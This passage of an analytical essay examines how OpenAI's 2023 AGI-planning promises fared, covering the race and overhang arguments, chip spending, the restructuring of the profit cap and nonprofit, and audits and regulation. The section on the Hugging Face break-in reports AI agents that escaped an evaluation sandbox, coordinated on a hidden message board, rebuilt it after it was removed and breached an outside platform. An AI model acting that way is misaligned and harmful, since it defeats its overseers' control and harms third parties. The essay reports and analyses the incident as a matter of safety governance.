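Alexander doubted that the lost time would be regained later. OpenAI had thought it was building a lead, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and small startups had matched its image generator. Alignment researchers told him that existing systems already gave them more than enough to work on. One of his readers, a safety researcher, wrote that nobody yet understood how even AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, worked internally. The plan also required companies to start behaving responsibly just when their products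 were most lucrative, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis.

Later events have weakened the race argument in particular. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a later essay on the pace of AI development, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as setting that pace together in the industry's "most pivotal race", which would leave neither company with a lead to give up.

### Whether the lessons carry over

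Mowshowitz accepted that "one shot" situations were the right thing to worry about and asked whether releasing systems and then improving them was a good way to guard against such situations. He saw three big downsides. Gradual deployment would speed up AI development and encourage a race. It would also lead companies to rely on safety methods that worked on weak systems, though he expected most of these methods to fail on powerful ones. And when a version became dangerous, its makers might well not realise it. They would face their one shot just as their methods stopped working, with the system already connected to the internet.

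He did not think ChatGPT or GPT-4 was close to this point. He feared that a company whose habits and income depended on regular releases would find it very hard to stop when the time came. He also thought that outside review before a release could come too late. If a newly trained system was dangerous enough, letting people test it might already give it a way to do harm, so the review had to come before training.

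The argument that lessons won't carry over depends a good deal on a fast takeoff. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, a safety method will probably fail only a little at first, and its designers can repair it. Several LessWrong readers thought this gradual progress was more likely. One found the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky feared "grossly implausible" and resented the suggestion that anyone who disagreed must not know the arguments. Another put its probability at 1 to 5 percent, because a smarter AI would still run into limits on computing power. They thought it unreasonable to expect Altman to plan mainly for a scenario he probably considered unlikely.

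Even the reader who had called OpenAI's statements "cheap words" felt some sympathy for learning by doing. If people can survive AGI only by getting everything right the first time, it's not crazy to look for ways to get more than one try. But the reader also thought that ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race. The reader wrote that a short timeline might help companies coordinate if they were really trying to, but that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shortened the timeline and made coordination worse.

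### The demand for chips

Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024) covered a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman, a year after the post, wanted to raise between $5 trillion and $7 trillion to build chip factories, a sum far larger than the existing semiconductor industry. This plan was very hard to reconcile with the argument about overhang.

Alexander (2024), in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, roughly estimated the cost of future AI models to explain why anyone would want that much money. GPT-3 had cost about $4 million to train and GPT-4 about $100 million. If each generation continued to cost some thirty times as much as the last, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 about $2 trillion, and GPT-7 might need as much computing power as the whole world had. A chip shortage would therefore slow AI down, which Alexander thought was good for safety.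 The overhang argument had relied on the chip supply being limited, and a sudden, enormous increase would remove that limit. He wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the argument were "feeling betrayed right now". He concluded that the company really was interested in safety, but only as far as was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

In a passage quoted under the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Mowshowitz said more bluntly that the chip plan invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy".

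Altman had defenders on LessWrong, where readers of the same essay argued at length over whether more chips would make takeoff faster or slower. One, who worked on AI chips, thought the danger came from hardware lying idle. If nobody invested in AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper, $7 trillion worth of hardware would cost about $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly put it to use. But if every new chip went straight into a working AI cluster, developers would see problems as they appeared. The chips would also be so specialised that they might not run a very different kind of AI. Another reader replied that if a limited supply of chips was the main thing preventing dangerous AGI, relieving the shortage was the last thing anyone should do.

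The defence is right that chips in use are not spare, but their owner can reassign them. A company running chatbots in vast data centres could, on the day it built an AGI, switch many of those data centres to running copies of the AGI that do AI research. Specialised chips would prevent this only if the first AGI were built very differently from present models.

Altman does not seem to have raised the $7 trillion, but in 2025 he announced that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over time. By Alexander's figures, 30 gigawatts is one and a half times the output of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's biggest power station. Altman hoped eventually to add a gigawatt every week. In the 2023 post, he had suggested that the most advanced projects might one day have to limit how fast their computing power grew.

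A simpler explanation than bad faith, suggested by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that Altman may think faster AI is good because it would benefit people alive now, and also want some safety work. That view is coherent, but it doesn't depend on the overhang argument. Altman may also have changed his mind about overhangs, in which case he should have corrected the footnote.

### The Hugging Face break-in

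In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI tested whether developers learn from experience in time. During an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from what the company had called a "tightly controlled digital testing ground", as the German broadcaster DW reported, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

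Altman's defenders can cite this as support. Nobody could have used GPT-3 to study how large groups of agents cooperate to break rules. The problem was discovered in systems that were still far from superintelligence, and OpenAI and outside investigators could then examine it and publish their findings. Alexander's imaginary OpenAI had hoped for roughly this kind of warning.

But the agents were being tested, so gradual release to the public didn't expose the problem. The harm to outsiders happened during the evaluation itself, much as Mowshowitz had feared when he argued for review before training.

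OpenAI also had earlier chances to learn. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. In early July it found the message board, cleared it, repaired the weakness the agents had been using and resumed training. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), two days later the agents had set up a new board by a completely different method, and they went on to coordinate more aggressively. Gradual deployment assumes that a developer sees a problem, understands it and fixes it before the next system makes it worse, but in this case OpenAI saw the problem and mistakenly thought it had fixed it.

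Cotra has since called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one the world will get. If that is right, the fire-alarm argument was half right, since a warning came before a catastrophe but perhaps not long before. The break-in doesn't prove Soares and Mowshowitz right either. They predicted a sudden jump that no amount of practice would prepare anyone for, but the systems released since 2023 have improved in a series of very fast steps, none of which has been beyond recovery. Nor do those years prove that Altman's method works, because Mowshowitz never expected the early systems to be the dangerous ones. Altman got the short timeline he wanted, but whether a slow takeoff comes with it depends on systems more powerful than any OpenAI has yet released.

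## Whether the commitments would bind OpenAI

A real commitment specifies who will do what, and when or in what circumstances, and someone else can judge whether they did it. Most of the promises in Altman's post were statements of intent that lacked at least one of these elements, and some were only opinions.

OpenAI thought it "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". Altman did not write that OpenAI would submit to any audits, who would carry them out or what would happen if a system failed. He promised only to "talk about this in more detail later this year". He was even vaguer about outside review before training and limits on the growth of computing power, which he wrote "may be important" "at some point". He also considered it important to have public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing one, and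 for governments to have insight into runs "above a certain scale", but he did not propose any standards or specify the scale.

The features of OpenAI's structure were firmer because the cap on returns and the nonprofit's control already existed in legal documents, though OpenAI could try to change them. The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter uses the words "we commit", but it covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and its typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

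### What the critics asked for

Alexander called the clause a great start and asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI, and which projects were value-aligned and safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer "trigger-action plans", alone or with outside experts. These would state which events activated each promise and what the company would then do, so that nobody could change the terms later. He set himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of this.

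Alexander's distrust came partly from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in fraud a few months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also published well-written statements about doing good. Alexander had liked many of the people at FTX and thought many of them had believed in what they were doing. He now wished he had followed the rule of considering that such people might be lying, or might be less clever than they thought, so that their plan would go wrong before they reached the good part. The second possibility is the more useful warning about OpenAI because it applies even if everyone there is honest.

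Alexander still advised people to "take the W" (accept the win). He said they should thank OpenAI, help it turn its statements into real commitments and hold it to them, but they did not have to like the company or stop preparing for betrayal. He thought public opinion could enforce some of the promises and courts might enforce others.

Mowshowitz also liked the Charter clause and the profit cap but warned that "charters and profit limitations have a way of changing, including at OpenAI". Soares cared more about OpenAI's actions than its words.

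A defender of Altman could reply that precise triggers would have been foolish in February 2023, when nobody knew what the next systems would be like. That is a fair reason to expect to revise the triggers. But a company that has published a threshold must at least explain publicly why it is changing it, and writing "at some point" creates no such obligation.

### "That point is now"

Altman's post said that outside review and limits on computing power might become important at some point. Less than four weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted this remark and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

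The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4, but not for a halt to AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that systems following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

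The letter was much closer to a trigger-action plan than anything in Altman's post, but it did not explain how to determine before training a system whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4, or what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

Altman replied at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023) and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. According to Gizmodo, he agreed that safety standards had to rise as AI became more capable but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it". His criticism was reasonable, since the letter's threshold was just the strongest model on the market. But he did not offer a better threshold, and the phrase "at some point" came from his own post.

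At the end of May 2023, Sam Altman signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. But the statement required much less of him, because it did not call for anyone to stop doing anything.

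OpenAI had by then published a more detailed proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that governments might set up a joint project, or that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. They also wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the use of dangerous systems. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it might one day impose.

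With this proposal, Altman more or less kept his promise to talk about audits later in the year. But OpenAI also wanted companies to be free to build less powerful models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. In February, Altman had thought it important that "efforts like ours" be audited before releasing new systems. The two positions are compatible if the earlier audits were meant to be voluntary. Even so, the strict rules now applied to future systems, and the proposal still gave no date and no number for the threshold.

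### The promises in December 2026

| What Altman described in 2023 | State in December 2026 | Who decides whether OpenAI complies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | Outsiders have tested some models; OpenAI has agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December | Mostly OpenAI; the agreement has no penalties |
| Outside review before training | No general requirement | Nobody |
| Limits on the growth of computing power | No agreement; OpenAI has planned enormous growth | Nobody |
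| Public standards for stopping, releasing and withdrawing models | OpenAI has its own published framework and supports shared standards | OpenAI, including the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Government insight into large training runs | Partial, through European and state law | Regulators |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Still in the Charter, with no firmer trigger | OpenAI |
| Cap on investors' returns | Abolished in October 2025 | No longer applies |
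| Nonprofit's power to override profit | Kept for safety and security; narrower elsewhere | The nonprofit's board, supervised by two state attorneys general |

### The profit cap and the nonprofit

In 2019, OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the investment. The limit for the first investors was 100 times, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI wrote in its post that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

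In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a revised version on 28 October 2025. This removed the cap, and all shareholders now own "the same type of traditional stock", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

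Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, gave the company's case for the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and would have more money for charity as the business grew, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. The new structure would also make it easier to raise capital.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, which the coalition had fought, but regretted the loss of profits above the cap. It estimated that the nonprofit had previously owned about 2 percent of the company, plus the right to all profits above investors' limits. The Foundation is therefore probably better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary, very successful company, but may be worse off if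 AGI brings the almost unlimited profits for which the cap was designed. Outsiders can't calculate how high profits would have to be for the old arrangement to be worth more, because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the old caps or of the extra shares.

Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the extra shares would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution was better. OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". In 2023 Altman wanted to limit the incentive to grow, so on this point Mowshowitz's warning came true in less than three years.

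The nonprofit kept some of its control. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, who must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

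These terms meet the test for a commitment better than anything in Altman's post, because they name who has the power and let outside officials enforce the agreement. But while the committee can halt a release, no specific event requires it to. The nonprofit's position is also weaker in other respects. It no longer has a separate right to govern AGI once somebody builds it, and the California agreement does not mention the power Altman had described to cancel the company's obligations to shareholders.

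The nonprofit's board also overlaps heavily with the company's. When the deal closed, every Foundation director sat on both boards except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Weissman overlooked one attempt, in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The four had the legal power to override the business but could not keep Altman out. A committee that stopped a very profitable release might face similar pressure, though it could now cite the agreements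 with two attorneys general.

### Whether OpenAI would still step aside

In April 2026 Altman published a new list of principles that did not repeat the stop-and-assist promise. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained that clause in August, so Euronews (2026) went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI had also promised California that it would publish the Charter, a promise that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office described as "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain noted that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not.

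In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This covers more situations than the clause because it does not depend on a rival being ahead. But Altman did not promise to stop competing, and he did not say who would decide that such a period had begun. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but did not explain how the new ones related to the clause.

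OpenAI does not seem to have published the firmer plan that Alexander wanted. The clause also has a loophole that he only hinted at in his questions. It applies only when another project is likely to reach AGI first, so a company that always believes it is ahead will never have to act on it.

### Slowing down and the law

OpenAI's main public standard for releasing models is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how to test them for severe risks and decide what safeguards they need. The company can revise it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk of mass manipulation and disinformation, and would instead handle that risk through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its products. The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival released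 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Even with those conditions, the provision fits poorly with the stop-and-assist clause, which was meant to keep competition from weakening safety.

OpenAI's statements about slowing down became more definite during 2026. In June, the company called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of the most advanced AI development "when needed". In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that when the risk was unacceptable OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". He said that the company had done this before and that its framework required it. He also wrote that if OpenAI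 could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of AI capability, it should put the standards first.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to a general promise to stop, but OpenAI itself would still judge whether a risk was unacceptable. Lehane acknowledged that advanced AI laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He wanted Congress to replace this arrangement with mandatory national rules, independent assessments and reporting of serious incidents.

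Until then, Lehane wanted the states to act. OpenAI had supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he endorsed four more California bills. One would create a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before but had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual outside audits of the most advanced developers, arguing that such rules should be federal. By Soares's standard, support for a binding law is better evidence than a blog post, though Congress had not passed the national rules OpenAI wanted.

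Governments now have some of the insight into large training runs that Altman recommended. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before training, which is when Mowshowitz thought outside review had to happen.

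### Outside evaluators

Alexander guessed that Altman's remarks about audits referred to ARC Evals, a new project that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals had tested early versions of GPT-4 but did not have the final version that OpenAI released. This outside testing was useful, but an audit in the usual sense would require access to the finished product and a standard that the product could fail.

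ARC Evals later became METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Weeks after METR published its report in late August, its contact with OpenAI's staff became part of a bitter dispute.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides for the Associated Press. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

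Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety before its short-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

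The public evidence, as Chan presents it, does not settle who was right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even while helping an evaluator. But outside evaluators depend heavily on what employees tell them, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably share less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with an evaluator.

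The White House was meanwhile pressing for outside checks. On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. In October the administration's AI task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

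The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

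OpenAI has a date for hiring an auditor, nearly four years after Altman's post. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies' deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. They are therefore due to choose their auditors before they have settled the standards. Hiring an auditor is a smaller step than an independent audit before each new system's release, which Altman called important in 2023.
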